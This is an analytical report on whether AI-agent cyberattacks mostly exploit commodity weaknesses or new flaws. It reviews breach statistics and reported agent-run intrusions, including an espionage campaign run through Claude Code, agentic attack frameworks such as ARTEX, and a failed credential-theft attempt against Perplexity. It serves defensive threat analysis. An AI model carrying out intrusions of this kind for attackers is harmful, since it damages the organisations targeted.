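# Known Weaknesses and New Exploits in Cyberattacks by AI Agents

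## What is the question, and what do its terms mean?

AI agents can now carry out large parts of a cyberattack. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and reacting to the results. An agent attacking a company's network can look for a way in, try what it finds and choose its next step with little or no human direction. Many of the weaknesses it finds will be familiar to any security team, such as a server with no login, a leaked password or software that nobody has updated for a year. But language models have also become good at discovering flaws that the software's makers did not know about. This report asks whether familiar weaknesses or newly discovered flaws will do most of the harm over the next year or two. The answer matters because the remedies differ. An organisation can add a login to a server in an afternoon, but an unknown flaw has no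 fix to install, so the organisation has to limit how far an intruder can get and detect the intrusion quickly.

In November 2026, John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, said that attackers are, for the most part, "still going after known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale". Matthews reports the statement in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (2026). It accompanied Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a quarterly report on how attackers use AI. Richard Horne, who heads the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), had made much the same point two weeks earlier. According to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), Horne said the risk arises because attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated vulnerabilities at scale, and "not because AI has invented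 new ways to attack us".

Horne's agency had earlier emphasized instead AI that finds flaws and builds ways to use them. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, forecast that the most significant AI development in cyber would "highly likely" come from vulnerability research and exploit development.

The two positions are closer than they look. The NCSC forecast the discovery of flaws in "code or configuration", and a missing login is a configuration flaw. An agent that found ten thousand open servers would support both Hultquist's position and the forecast. The agency also expected AI to improve attackers' existing methods "rather than creating novel threat vectors". On its fixed scale of likelihood, AI would "almost certainly" help attackers exploit known vulnerabilities. The agency gave a lower rating, "highly likely", to AI improving the discovery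 of unknown ones, and only for skilled groups able to adapt or build their own models.

In early 2025, the NCSC thought fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027, but at least that part of its forecast is now dated. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google's analysts described what they believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. Whether that attack was "advanced" is debatable, since it left noisy traces, but a forecast from early 2025 is weak evidence about 2027. People still dispute how much of the harm will come through flaws that defenders could have closed long ago, and how much through flaws that they had little or no time to close. Settling that dispute first requires defining the terms.

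### Attackers, frameworks and tests

An agentic attack framework is software that directs one or more AI agents through an intrusion. Its developers often built it for authorised security testing. The NCSC calls such software "agentic offensive frameworks", and Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency describes it as red-teaming software that people now use beyond its defensive purpose. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) covers intrusions that used ARTEX and similar frameworks. A framework is separate from the language model that does its reasoning, so it can become more capable when its operator switches to a better model. The NCSC found attackers pairing these frameworks with cheap open models or with model access bought from illegal resellers.

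A red team is a group of people or agents authorised to attack an organisation to test it. A cyber range is a simulated network built for testing attackers and defenders. If a range's designers planted weaknesses for the attacker to find, success shows skill with weaknesses of that kind. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models recently solved the hardest range of the UK's AI Security Institute, which contained no planted weaknesses. That is a different kind of achievement, but a success rate alone does not distinguish between the two.

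Initial access is an intruder's first entry into a network. The attack rarely ends there, because the machines an intruder can reach from the internet seldom hold anything valuable. Statistics on how breaches happen usually describe this step and can leave out most of what happened afterwards.

The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists identified flaws in products that attackers are known to have exploited. It doesn't include a server that a company left without a password or an employee's stolen login, so it can't show how often attackers need a software flaw at all.

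### Three groups of weakness

The NCSC defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness or flaw in a system or process. Sorting weaknesses by whether a remedy existed, and for how long, helps show what defenders could have done.

Commodity weaknesses are those a defender could have removed well before the attack. Some are misconfigurations, where the software works as designed but someone has set up the system unsafely, for example by leaving a server without a login. Others are weak or stolen credentials, meaning passwords, keys and anything else that proves identity to a computer. The rest are software flaws that an organisation has left unpatched long after the fix came out. Google says that most organisations struggle with weak passwords, credentials left on disk and accounts with more privileges than they need, and that agents excel at spotting these problems.

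Newly patched flaws are software flaws whose fix is public but not yet installed everywhere. Specialists call any flaw with a public fix an n-day, whether the fix is a day old or ten years old. The term includes flaws from two of the groups, so a claim that "AI agents exploit n-days" could mean that the victims were careless or that they were only a few hours late installing a fix.

Zero-days are software flaws that attackers can use before the maker has a fix. The NCSC defines them by whether a fix is available, while Otto describes them as flaws unknown to vendors, so a flaw that the maker knows about but has not yet fixed is a zero-day only under the NCSC's definition. The NCSC's definition is more useful because what matters to defenders is whether a fix is available.

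A single flaw can pass through all three groups without any change in its code. It begins as a zero-day, becomes a newly patched flaw on the day the fix ships, and becomes a commodity weakness on every machine whose owner never installs the fix. AI-assisted defence therefore adds to the newly patched group as it shrinks the zero-day group. Martin reports that Horne noted large technology providers now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in one month. Each of those flaws stays dangerous until users install the fix.

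The line between "newly patched" and "long unpatched" is a convention, because no technical event marks when a recent fix becomes an old one. Abdullahi (2026), in *Switzerland Confirms First AI-Assisted Cyberattacks*, reports that Switzerland urges organisations to install critical patches on internet-facing systems within 24 hours. A company that loses its data through a flaw whose patch was released two weeks earlier was 13 days late by that standard, but the flaw would still count as new for a company that updates its servers once a month. The same deadline doesn't suit every machine, since a web server can often restart overnight while a controller in a power station may have to wait for a scheduled shutdown. Moving the line from a day to a month could shift many breaches from one group to the other, so a finding that attackers "used old flaws" means little without the dates.

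### One breach, five versions

Suppose a retailer has forgotten about a test server. The server is on the internet, requires no login, and holds a file with the password to the customer database. An AI agent finds the server, reads the file and copies the database. The table starts from this case, and each row changes one fact in the row above it.

| How the agent gets into the test server | Group |
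|---|---|
| The server has no login | Commodity weakness (misconfiguration) |
| The server has a login, but its password leaked last year | Commodity weakness (stolen credential) |
| The password is safe, but the login software has a flaw whose fix came out two years ago | Commodity weakness (long unpatched) |
| The fix came out yesterday | Newly patched flaw |
| No fix exists | Zero-day |

The table sorts the versions by initial access, but in all five the agent reaches the customers' data because someone left a password in a file. That is a commodity weakness, even where the agent came in through a zero-day. An investigator who records only initial access would file the last version under "zero-day" and miss that an ordinary precaution would have protected the database. One who records every weakness would file it under both "zero-day" and "commodity weakness". Both methods are defensible,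 but they produce different statistics from the same breach.

### What counts as new

"New" can describe the flaw, the route or the tool, and arguments about AI often slide from one to another.

A novel attack path is a new way into a system, through either a zero-day or a new combination of known weaknesses. Suppose that the retailer's test server holds no password but can send messages to an internal help desk, that the help desk resets accounts on request, and that one of those accounts can read the database. Each arrangement may look tolerable to the person responsible for it, but together they create a route that nobody had noticed. No software update will close it, because no program is faulty. Unlike with a zero-day, though, any one of the three owners could block this route. An agent that patiently tries combinations could find many such routes, so a breach can be a new attack even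 if it uses only old weaknesses.

An exploit is a working way to make a flaw do what the attacker wants. Attackers reuse published exploits for years, and even a new exploit may target a flaw that is already known. The system behind the attack that Otto describes, which Google's researchers named exploit_agent, drafts new exploits for publicly known flaws just after software makers release fixes. After the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, patched two vulnerabilities on 21 October 2026, hundreds of purported exploits appeared within days, but most did not work and so were not exploits in this sense.

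An attack can be both novel and large in scale, although the dispute tends to treat these as alternatives. Google has reported its first case of an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit in a wide-scale attack, which Google may have prevented by discovering the exploit first. If AI makes zero-days easier to develop, attackers have less reason to save them for a few high-value targets.

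Whether an attack's method is new is a separate question from whether the flaw it exploits is new. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, matched 13,873 observations of malicious activity against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and every one fitted an existing category. The most dangerous actors stood out because they had AI run the sequence of steps by itself, which the catalogue has no entry for. These matches don't show that the flaws were old, because ATT&CK has a single entry for exploiting an internet-facing application, which covers both zero-days and ten-year-old flaws.

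### Three meanings of "main route"

Even if people agree on the groups and on every fact, they can still name different main routes. They may mean the route behind the most breaches, the route that does the most damage, or the route through which AI adds the most harm. For any one group of weaknesses, let *N* be the number of breaches in a year and *d* the average damage of each. The total damage is then *N* × *d*, and the harm added by AI is *N* × *d* in a world with AI agents minus *N* × *d* in the same world without them.

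An example with invented figures shows how much the answers can differ. For simplicity, AI changes the number of breaches in this example but not the damage per breach.

| Group | Breaches without AI | Breaches with AI | Damage per breach | Damage with AI | Damage added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commodity weaknesses | 100 | 120 | $0.1 million | $12 million | $2 million |
| Newly patched flaws | 5 | 15 | $1 million | $15 million | $10 million |
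| Zero-days | 2 | 2 | $10 million | $20 million | $0 |

In this example, commodity weaknesses account for 120 of the 137 breaches, zero-days cause the largest share of the damage, and newly patched flaws account for most of what AI added. With other numbers, commodity weaknesses could rank first on all three measures. Finding the real figures requires separate evidence for each measure.

Incidents are the easiest of the three to count, though the unit matters. Google's tally of exploited zero-days, which Otto puts at 22 for August 2026, counts flaws, and one flaw in widely used software can lead to a single victim or thousands. Damage is harder to measure because a few very large losses can outweigh all the others in a year's total, and because a stolen state secret has no agreed monetary value.

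Hultquist's "for the most part" refers to incidents. Horne warns of a rising risk, which is closer to harm added by AI. The NCSC's 2025 forecast was about the most significant development in attackers' abilities, and a new ability may cause few incidents for some time before it causes many.

The harm that AI adds is the most important measure of what AI has changed, but it is also the hardest to establish because nobody can observe the same year without AI. In the example of the retailer's open test server, if a human criminal with an ordinary scanning tool would have found the server the same week, AI added almost nothing, even though an AI agent did all the work. If the server would otherwise have sat unnoticed until someone switched it off, AI added the whole loss. The NCSC leans towards the second case. In the post that Martin covers, its staff wrote that a forgotten key that might once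 have escaped notice for years can now turn up in minutes. If that is right, AI can add almost all of the harm done through a weakness even when nothing about the weakness is new.

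## How do intruders usually get in?

Security companies publish yearly counts of how intruders first got into their victims' systems. The two best-known counts for 2025 agree that attackers exploited a software flaw in a little under a third of cases, more often than any other single route. Those flaws may be old or new. The larger count leaves out many misconfigurations, so flaws may not matter more than leaked passwords and open servers.

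### Verizon's 22,000 breaches

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches at organisations in 145 countries from November 2024 to October 2025. Verizon, a US telecommunications company, counts an incident as a breach only if an unauthorised person is confirmed to have obtained data. The report sets aside breaches caused by employees' mistakes or abuse of their own access. Of the remaining breaches, 31% began with an attacker exploiting a vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier. Credential abuse, the most common starting point the year before, fell from 22% to 13%. Phishing accounted for 16%. Another 6% began with pretexting, in which the attacker uses an invented story to persuade someone to help, often by phone.

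Part of the fall in credential abuse comes from Verizon adding pretexting to its list of entry routes. If a caller poses as an employee, persuades the help desk to reset a password and logs in with the new one, Verizon now counts pretexting as the entry route, whereas before it could have counted the breach as credential abuse. Without the change, credential abuse would have stood at 16%, so the new method explains three of the nine percentage points of the fall. Exploitation would still have come first by a wide margin.

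These figures describe only the first step that investigators could identify. When every stage is counted, credential abuse is again the most common method, appearing in 39% of the breaches. Verizon also examined maps of who can access what inside organisations' networks. In 16% of the organisations, an intruder with an ordinary user's privileges had roughly an 80% chance or better of taking over a key administrator account or system.

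Almost a hundred contributors, including incident-response firms, police forces and insurers, supply Verizon's data. Verizon adds its own investigations and publicly disclosed cases. For this edition, it gathered far more data in bulk on large extortion and espionage campaigns and on ransomware gangs, which typically lock a victim's files and demand payment. One campaign can use a single flaw against hundreds of companies, so the extra data may account for some of the rise in exploitation. Verizon warns that ransomware may be overrepresented because examples are plentiful. Its margin of error for breaches, at least 0.9 percentage points, covers chance variation but not a skewed sample.

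Other breaches never enter the data. Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk expert who wrote an appendix to Verizon's report, points out that before a breach is counted, an attack has to succeed, someone has to notice it, and a usable account of it has to reach a contributor. If an intruder copies a database from a forgotten server and leaves, the theft may go unnoticed. The 31% is therefore a share of recorded breaches, not any organisation's chance of suffering one.

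### Mandiant's investigations

Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, found almost the same figure in a different sample. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that attackers got in through exploits in 32% of the intrusions the firm investigated in 2025. The next most common routes were voice phishing, in which the attacker deceives someone over the phone (11%), prior compromise (10%), and stolen credentials (9%).

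| How the intruder got in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited a software flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Used stolen credentials | 13% | 9% |
| Phishing | 16% | 6% (email only) |
| Pretexting or voice phishing | 6% | 11% |
| Prior compromise | no separate figure | 10% |

Verizon's and Mandiant's categories don't match exactly. Verizon's pretexting includes deception by text message and email as well as by voice, and Mandiant's "prior compromise", in which one group breaks in and then passes its access to another, has no counterpart on Verizon's list. Prior compromise was the most common route in Mandiant's ransomware cases, at 30%, twice its share in 2024. The label doesn't show what weakness let the first group in. Kutscher mentions malicious advertisements and fake prompts that trick users into running harmful commands, neither of which requires a software flaw.

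The two companies also differ on how long exploitation has been the most common way in. It topped Verizon's list for the first time in the report's 19 years, but it has led Mandiant's for six years running. If Mandiant's sample is any guide, software flaws were the leading way into its clients' networks well before AI agents could carry out attacks, so their lead in 2025 is poor evidence that AI has changed how intruders get in.

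Mandiant's sample is narrower than Verizon's. *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) draws its figures from Mandiant's own investigations of targeted attacks during 2025. Organisations tend to hire outside investigators for serious intrusions, so the sample probably underrepresents small businesses and minor thefts.

Mandiant's known entry routes may understate how often the most careful attackers use zero-days, because evidence of how they got in may be missing. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, stealthy malware that keeps a way into a network open, lasted 393 days on average. Organisations commonly keep activity logs for only 90 days, so the record of the intruder's arrival may be gone by the time anyone investigates. Kutscher associates such long, quiet intrusions with espionage groups that target routers and other equipment at the edge of a network, sometimes through zero-days.

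Kutscher does not consider 2025 "the year where breaches were the direct result of AI", and writes that the "vast majority" of successful intrusions still came from "fundamental human and systemic failures". Mandiant did find attackers using AI, including malware that looked for AI tools on a victim's computer and used them to search for configuration files. Verizon's study of how attackers use AI also found mostly well-known techniques. But both companies' breach data end in 2025, and Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) notes that its data predate the latest advances in frontier models. These counts are best read as a baseline for how intruders got in before AI agents were carrying out much of the work in attacks.

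### Where the misconfigurations went

Verizon counts misconfigurations as errors and leaves breaches caused by errors out of its comparison of entry routes. The intrusion through the retailer's open test server could therefore be missing from the figures that show exploitation of vulnerabilities overtaking the use of credentials.

Verizon reports breaches caused by errors separately and recorded 1,750 confirmed cases. The three most common kinds of error were misconfiguration, sending data to the wrong person, and losing data. In a typical misconfiguration, someone puts a data store on the internet without proper access controls. Security researchers find most of these data stores and try to warn the owners. Verizon doesn't know how often someone else copied the data first, so the true number of thefts could be much higher.

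Inspecting systems directly reveals far more unsafe settings than breach reports do. In one set of cloud data, Verizon found that 37% of organisations had an administrator account without multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity so that a stolen password isn't enough to log in. It took about a month to resolve half of the multifactor authentication problems in suppliers' cloud systems, and almost eight months to resolve half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions. Among ordinary desktops and servers, 97% failed a check on how many wrong passwords they allow before locking an account.

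Such percentages measure opportunities for attackers, and the inspections apply stricter standards than many organisations aim for. A computer that allows unlimited password guesses may sit behind several other defences, and an attacker may never try to guess its password. Comparing the 97% with the 31% therefore doesn't show that bad settings cause more breaches than software flaws. The 97% does show that an attacker able to check many systems with little effort would find plenty of weaknesses.

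US agencies had described the same problem before AI agents became capable attackers. In October 2023 the National Security Agency and CISA published a list of ten common misconfigurations in large organisations' networks, based largely on tests and inspections by their own teams. The list included unsafe default settings, weak multifactor authentication, accounts with too many privileges and poor patching. People compiling breach statistics would normally record a break-in caused by poor patching as an exploited vulnerability, so the boundary between "misconfiguration" and "vulnerability" depends partly on who is classifying the weakness.

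### Why cloud figures point both ways

Cloud services show most clearly how much the sample matters. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026), which covers the second half of 2025, found that attackers were increasingly getting in through third-party software that customers run themselves on Google's infrastructure. Security Boulevard's *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report #13 (H1 2026) Is Out!* (2026) quotes the share as 44.5%. Weak or absent credentials accounted for 27%, according to ISMS.online's *The Path of Least Resistance*. This was the first time software flaws had come out ahead since Google Cloud began publishing these reports in 2021.

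"Absent credentials" is a useful category because it includes open servers, which Verizon's comparison can miss. Intruders can also exploit software flaws and unsafe settings together. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes attackers targeting unpatched applications and permissive firewall rules set by customers. If such a rule lets the whole internet reach an application meant only for staff, an attacker may need both the rule and a flaw in the application to get in. Either a patch or a tighter rule would stop that attack, but a statistic might record only an exploited vulnerability.

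The shift towards software flaws may have causes other than AI. In a Security Boulevard post, a member of the team that released the report responds to the idea that AI is producing more zero-days by saying that "a dozen more mundane answers may be correct". One explanation, from ISMS.online, is that Google had made credentials harder to compromise on its platform, so attackers looked for another way in. If that is right, the growing share of intrusions through software flaws could partly reflect better protection of passwords.

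SecurityWeek reports that in Mandiant's own cloud investigations, voice phishing began 23% of intrusions, the compromise of a third party 17%, stolen credentials 16% and software exploits only 6%. Two criminal groups, ShinyHunters and Scattered Spider, were responsible for much of the voice phishing. The share of software exploits was 44.5% in Google's other set of cloud figures, which covers an overlapping period.

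The most likely explanation is that "the cloud" covers different things. A company that rents a bare server has to patch the programs it installs there, while one that rents a finished service, such as an online customer database, leaves most of the patching to the provider. Attackers targeting a finished service will often find it easier to deceive an employee who has access. Expert Insights' *83% of Breaches Now Tied to Account Compromise, Google Warns* (2026) reports that compromised identities played a part in 83% of cloud and online-software intrusions in the same Google report. That figure counts any involvement and draws on incident-response cases, so it doesn't contradict the 44.5%. An organisation's own mix of rented servers and rented services is a better guide to what it should fix than either average.

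### How many exploited flaws were zero-days?

Verizon's 31% and Mandiant's 32% both combine zero-days with flaws that already had a fix, so zero-days started at most about a third of the breaches in each sample. The real share must be lower, because attackers also use old flaws. For example, Verizon attributes a rise in exploitation within its category of basic web application attacks to several large cases in which organisations had left flaws unpatched.

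Verizon studied the KEV catalogue, which listed 1,526 flaws in February 2026, to see which ones attackers keep using. It found exploitation activity against 991 of them during the preceding 12 months. Nearly half of those were under almost constant attack, with activity on 96% of days on average. Only 20% of these constantly attacked flaws had entered the public vulnerability database in 2024 or 2025, so organisations had had about two years' notice of the other 80%.

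This is good evidence that attackers still use old flaws, but it measures attempts rather than successful break-ins. An automated scanner can try the same old exploit against a million machines every day and get into none of them. A zero-day used once against a well-chosen target would barely show up in such data, even if the theft was enormous.

Verizon's review of the year comes closest to a direct split between new and known flaws. It reports that attackers exploited 29% of KEV flaws before public disclosure in 2025. For roughly seven in ten, the first known attack came on or after the day the flaw became public. The 29% only approximates the share of zero-days, because a fix often, but not always, arrives with disclosure. It also excludes zero-days that nobody has caught, since it covers only flaws known to have been exploited.

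Zero-days would have started about 9% of the breaches in Verizon's data (29% of 31%) only if the average zero-day had as many victims as the average flaw with a fix, and there is no reason to expect that. Some zero-days have many victims. In 2025, according to Verizon, a ransomware gang compromised more than 100 organisations using one in Oracle's E-Business Suite, a set of programs for running a company's finances and operations. SecurityWeek reports that Mandiant encountered GoldVein, which the attackers used in that campaign to download further malware, more often than any other malware that year.

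Intruders can also exploit the same flaw both before and after a patch is released. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint, which companies use to share documents. At least two groups exploited it before a patch existed, and three more did so after patches came out in late July 2025. A table that lists the flaw as "exploited as a zero-day" doesn't separate the victims attacked before the patches from those attacked after.

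### Known flaws that stay open

Many known flaws remain available to attackers. Verizon used scans from more than 13,000 organisations to examine every KEV flaw found on their systems in 2025, whatever its age. The organisations had fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% the year before. They had fixed 58% on some machines but not others, and had not fixed the remaining 16% anywhere. A partial fix may still let an intruder in, because a single forgotten machine can be enough.

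The median time to fix a flaw completely rose from 32 days to 43. That median can cover only finished fixes, and organisations had fully fixed only about a quarter of the flaws. The typical flaw therefore stays open somewhere in the organisation for longer than the median suggests. Another set of Verizon's data tracks each flaw on each machine from the day a scanner finds it. After 28 days, 35% of these cases were still open, up from 27% a year earlier. Verizon expects about 9% to stay open indefinitely.

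The decline came as defenders faced more work. The typical organisation had 16 KEV flaws to deal with in 2025, up from 11. Defenders patched 63.7 million cases before the flaw had entered the catalogue, 30% more than in 2024, but those early fixes fell from 17% of all cases to 12% because the total grew faster. In every year that Verizon studied, between 60% and 70% of cases remained open after a week, however mature the organisation. Attackers therefore have time to use a flaw after its fix comes out, even against well-run companies.

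### Can the average exploit come before the patch?

Time-to-exploit is the number of days from a patch's release to the first known exploitation of the flaw. The mean was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security, and Kutscher reports that it fell to an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative number means that attackers exploited the flaw before the patch was released. The widely repeated 2025 figure seems to make the speed of patching irrelevant, and Kutscher takes it to mean that exploitation is "routinely occurring before a patch is even released".

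A mean can turn negative without that being true. Take ten flaws. Attackers exploit one of them 100 days before its patch and each of the other nine three days after. The mean is

(−100 + 9 × 3) / 10 = −7.3 days.

Nine of the ten flaws had a patch before anyone exploited them, and the median time from patch to first exploitation was three days. An organisation that installed every patch within two days would have been safe from the first attacks on those nine.

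Unusually slow exploitation can distort the comparison between years just as badly. If attackers had taken 700 days instead of three to start using one of the nine flaws, the mean for the same ten flaws would rise to 62.4 days. In this invented example, changing one flaw in ten moves the mean about as much as the real fall from 63 days to −7. The real fall may well have broader causes, including more zero-days and faster exploitation of new patches, but we can't tell from two means how much each contributed. A median for each year, or the share of flaws exploited before their patch, would be far more informative.

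The mean also gives every flaw equal weight, regardless of how many organisations were attacked through it, so the mean time-to-exploit in the example would be −7.3 days in both of the following cases. If an espionage group kept the zero-day secret and used it against five organisations, while the other nine flaws were each used against 100, the zero-day would account for 5 of the 905 victims, or about 0.6%. If a criminal gang used the zero-day against 1,000 organisations, while the other flaws were each used against ten, it would account for 1,000 of the 1,090 victims, or about 92%.

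## Which weaknesses have attacks run by AI agents used?

Public reports of attacks run by AI agents begin in November 2025, and most date from the autumn of 2026. When the reports identify how the agents got in, the weakness was usually an ordinary one, such as a poor login or an exposed password. Known exceptions include exploit_agent, which targeted flaws that PHP's maintainers had just patched. But several reports describe what the agents did in more detail than the weaknesses they used, and the attacks that investigators notice may not be typical.

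### Hundreds of firewalls and no firewall flaw

*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, gives the clearest account of how an attacker got in. A Russian-speaking attacker, probably one person or a small group looking for money, got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. These devices are firewalls, which filter the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. Their owners had left the management pages open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second proof of identity, all of which are commodity weaknesses. Amazon saw no exploitation of any flaw in the devices themselves.

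Inside several victims' networks, the attacker stole complete sets of login credentials and targeted the backups, which can precede a ransomware attack. At this stage the attacker also tried to exploit known software flaws, including one catalogued in 2019, but mostly failed. According to the attacker's notes, victims had patched the software or closed off the service. When a victim's defences were good, the attacker moved on to an easier victim.

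Verizon's and Mandiant's counts rank software flaws ahead of stolen credentials, but in this campaign weak logins worked and most attempts to exploit software flaws failed. The attacker's limited skill may explain the difference. AI wrote the tools and the plans, but a person had to carry them out, and Amazon found that this person couldn't build custom exploits or repair ones that failed. An agent able to fix its own failed exploits might have got further with these old flaws. The campaign is therefore poor evidence of what agents can do with unpatched software, though it is good evidence about weak logins.

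### Agents that did most of the work

AI had a much larger role in the espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful. A human operator assigned tasks to copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which worked "largely autonomously" from scouting the target to extracting its data. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, add that the attackers compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

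Guru and colleagues, who published their study through Anthropic, gave this group the maximum score on their scale of how much AI helps an attacker do harm. The group used 30 catalogued techniques, about as many as dozens of actors with medium scores, but its agents' autonomy set it apart. It is harder to tell whether the flaws were already known, because Anthropic lists "vulnerability discovery" among the agents' tasks, which can mean checking a target for publicly known flaws or finding new ones.

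By the second quarter of 2026, a criminal had also handed most of an operation to agents. Google made the case public in September, and The Hacker News covers it in *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, the attacker first broke into one organisation's cloud systems, then assembled the agents from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions. ITPro reports that planning, building and running the theft took less than six hours in all. The agents also did the troubleshooting without an operator.

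The agents took credentials, but it's unclear which weakness exposed them. A company may leave a password in a public file, or a software flaw may let an outsider read a private file. Google's analysts describe the campaign as both credential harvesting and "mass exploitation", so it could have involved either. Whatever the original weakness was, each stolen credential is a commodity weakness for whoever uses it next. Six hours of work can yield enough credentials for thousands of later break-ins, which will appear in breach statistics as caused by stolen credentials.

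### Three agencies in one week

In one week of November 2026, the British, Swiss and Italian cybersecurity agencies warned about attacks by AI agents. The British agency, the NCSC, made the broadest claim. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November, its staff wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Martin reports that they also found the agents' tools no better than those a typical attacker could already get. They thought standard good practice could prevent "nearly everything" they had seen.

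The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that attacks had not yet risen comparably. If both accounts are right, the rise came within about two months and didn't require a new kind of weakness. The spread of ready-made frameworks is a more likely cause.

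The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) lists the weaknesses that the NCSC named:

- credentials left in code repositories
- unsafe settings in the files that companies use to set up their systems automatically
- default or missing logins
- weaknesses in APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data

The first three are plainly commodity weaknesses, but an API weakness can be harder to classify. Suppose the retailer writes its own ordering program and forgets to check that customers can open only their own invoices. This kind of weakness is decades old, but the particular flaw exists only in the retailer's program and has no fix until the retailer writes one. That makes it a zero-day by the NCSC's definition. The agency's "none" is therefore best read as a statement about kinds of weakness. Agents that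 search exhaustively could still be finding many individual flaws that nobody had noticed.

The NCSC named ARTEX as the framework attracting the most attention. Martin writes that ARTEX was reportedly behind an intrusion at the European Commission in October, and that the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups are using it. Google describes recent intrusions with such frameworks as "highly-automated". Some of the incidents known to the NCSC caused downtime on internet-facing services, while others gave attackers a foothold for further activity.

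You can't tell which weakness an attack used from the name of its framework, because the same framework can use a leaked password against one victim and an unpatched flaw against another. The evidence that attacks with ARTEX used commodity weaknesses is mainly the NCSC's general finding.

#### Switzerland's five cases

Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre announced its first confirmed cases on 24 November. In *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, it wrote that every attack it knew of had succeeded. Two days later, however, its director, Florian Schütz, said that four of the five confirmed attacks had succeeded, according to *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (Constantin, 2026). Three of the five targets were operators of critical infrastructure, a category that includes electricity, water and telecoms suppliers, and attackers got into two of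 those three. Schütz said there were no major outages.

The agency didn't explain the change in the count. One possibility is that it learned of a fifth, unsuccessful attack after publishing its advisory.

The advisory gives default or easily guessed passwords and known software flaws as examples of what such agents exploit, but doesn't link a weakness to any of the five cases. It also names ARTEX and another framework, CyberStrikeAI, as examples of agents that anyone can access online, though The Hacker News notes that this doesn't mean the attackers used them. The Swiss cases are therefore good evidence that agents are breaking into real organisations, but weaker evidence of how they get in.

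#### Italy's combined weaknesses

Italpress' *L'ACN lancia l'allarme* (2026) reports a warning from CSIRT Italia, the incident-response team of Italy's cybersecurity agency, that AI agents can compromise numerous systems within a few hours. The team had observed such attacks itself, according to The Hacker News. The agents combined software vulnerabilities, misconfigurations and stolen credentials, working in parallel without human input and adapting within seconds.

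Such combinations can be new attack paths, so defenders may face unfamiliar problems as well as familiar ones. The Italian account is still compatible with the British one, because the NCSC was classifying individual weaknesses, while CSIRT Italia was describing how agents combine them.

Andrea Quacivi, the head of the Italian agency, nevertheless told chief executives to start with old problems. In Sky TG24's *Attacchi hacker in Italia, trovate tracce d'azione di agenti AI* (2026), Quacivi warns that technological debt (outdated systems and postponed maintenance) can become fatal at this level of threat. The advice fits the team's findings, since removing one old weakness can break a whole chain.

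### An attack that failed

In late October and early November 2026, an agent spent two weeks trying to steal cloud and AI-service credentials from Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine. The agent worked almost entirely on its own. At one point it sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, and the operation used more than 40 disposable accounts. According to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026), the agent never reached Perplexity's internal services, private customer data or secrets.

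The controls that worked were ordinary limits on how many requests each account could make and checks on the connections that Perplexity's servers made to other machines. The limits alone didn't stop the agent, which switched to a new account whenever it reached a limit. But the wave of new accounts was suspicious, and Perplexity's own agent platform flagged the activity on 2 November. Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, says the connection checks defeated every attempt to trick the servers into revealing credentials.

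The same operation reportedly obtained cloud credentials from two other companies, so Perplexity's successful defence doesn't show that most organisations would have stopped the attack. Perplexity is an AI company with an agent platform that could help monitor its systems, and a small manufacturer may not have one. Still, two weeks of rapid, automated attempts achieved nothing against a target that lacked the weaknesses they needed.

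### The cases side by side

The accounts give different amounts of detail about the weaknesses. The attacks they describe also became known in different ways, which affects how well they represent attacks in general.

| Case and date | Victims | Agents' share of the work | Kind of weakness | Outcome | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, disclosed November 2025 | About 30 targets | Most stages, with a person assigning tasks | Vulnerabilities and credentials; age of the flaws unclear | A handful of successful intrusions | Anthropic detected the activity |
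| Firewall campaign, January–February 2026 | Owners of over 600 devices in more than 55 countries | AI wrote plans and tools; a person ran the attack | Open management pages and weak logins | Stolen credentials; possible preparation for ransomware | AWS found the attacker's exposed server |
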